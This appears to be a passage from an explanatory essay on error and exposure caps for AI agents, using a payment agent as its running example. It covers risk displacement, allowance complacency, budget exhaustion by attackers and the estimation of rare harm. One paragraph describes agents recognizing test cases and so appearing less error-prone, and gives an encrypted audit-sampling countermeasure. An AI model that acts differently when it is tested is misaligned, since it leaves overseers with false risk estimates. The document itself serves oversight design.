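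Companies may not yet know enough to set such limits for AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It acknowledges that the arguments in this documentation will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior.

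### When a cap increases harm

A cap can increase total risk if it stops an agent from replacing a riskier process. At 1,000 payments a day, the payment agent reaches its cap after 100 days, and the company's staff have to make the year's other 265,000 payments. If staff make three serious errors per 10,000 payments, they add 79.5 errors to the agent's 10, for a total of 89.5. Without the cap, the agent would have made all the payments, with 36.5 errors.

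Staff may cost too much even when they are more careful than the agent. deVadoss shows that a regulator who counts only failures will always prefer the fallback with fewer failures, whatever it costs. Suppose the agent makes a serious error in 1 of every 10,000 payments, staff make half as many, and each error costs $100,000. Switching to staff then saves $5 per payment in expected losses, so it is worthwhile only if staff cost less than $5 more per payment than the agent.

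The company can avoid the first problem by applying one cap to all payments, whether an agent or a person makes them. The objection is also much weaker at 50,000 payments a day if most are new business that staff would never have handled. A regulator should therefore ask, before setting the cap, what would happen to the work it blocks.

Some of the activity that a limit prevents may go to a less careful company. Anthropic gives this as its main reason for abandoning its unconditional commitment. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers "would set the pace," and the world could become less safe.

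Whether a cap increases total errors depends on how much of the blocked work moves to a competitor and how much riskier the competitor's agent is. If the competitor's agent makes five errors per 10,000 payments and the capped agent makes one, the cap increases total errors once more than a fifth of the blocked payments move. A single cap for the whole industry would avoid the problem, but governments would have to agree on it and enforce it.

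*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that when developers measure only the risk they add to a changing baseline, total risk can rise without anyone noticing. Every developer could point to the others' models and conclude that its own adds little. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring the company to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the total. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the company's independent trust must approve it.

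### Treating the cap as an allowance

A company that is allowed ten serious errors a year and has had two by November may treat the remaining eight as permission to relax. An allowance can also hide a decline in quality. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) studied agents that run on compressed versions of language models. Compression caused more failures, but the agents recovered from them, so the damage stayed hidden until the testers allowed fewer errors. A regulator can discourage complacency by charging for every serious error, including those below the cap, and by not letting companies save unused allowance for later years.

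A fixed budget also lets attackers shut down an agent by using up the budget. Mohammadi tested a budget in which one project couldn't use more than 60 percent of the total. When that project went rogue, a neighboring one completed 89 percent of its work, compared with 48 percent when both drew on a single budget without that cap.

### Estimating rare harm

A limit on expected harm depends on accurate estimates of that harm. When Mohammadi's budget deducted half the correct amount for each purchase, actual losses exceeded the limit in 32 percent of runs. When it deducted four times the correct amount, agents could complete only 5 percent of their proposed business. Deducting too much is safer, and a company is more likely to notice the error because it can see the blocked purchases. Relationships between losses are harder to estimate. When a shared event reduced the average recovery from 75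 to 25 percent of a purchase's value, losses exceeded the limit in 59 percent of runs, even though the budget showed no violation.

Direct evidence accumulates slowly when errors are as rare as the cap requires. To show with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 5.5 in 10 million, the payment agent would need about 5.5 million actions without a serious error. At 50,000 actions a day, that takes almost four months, and any significant update to the agent could make the evidence obsolete. Methods that forecast rare behavior from small tests can help, but their forecasts are often off by as much as a factor of ten. Experts disagree on how to fill the gap in evidence. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one participant doubts that combining answers to many narrow technical questions is more accurate than asking specialists to estimate the yearly risk directly.

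Tests can also underestimate risk if the agent recognizes them. An agent that recognizes half of its test cases and makes no errors in those will appear half as error-prone as it is. deVadoss suggests sampling real work instead. Before the work begins, the auditor chooses which actions to check and publishes an encrypted record of the choice, so the agent can't tell which actions are in the sample and the auditor can't change the selection afterwards. The auditor checks the results once the actions are complete. This works for wrong payments, which leave a trace, but a sample is unlikely to include a disaster that happens once in a million actions.

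When estimates are this poor, a cap on exposure is more dependable than a cap on expected harm. The company can count the agent's payments and limit their value without knowing the error rate. It still has to guess how many payments are safe, but if it guesses wrong, it can lose at most the value of the payments it allowed.
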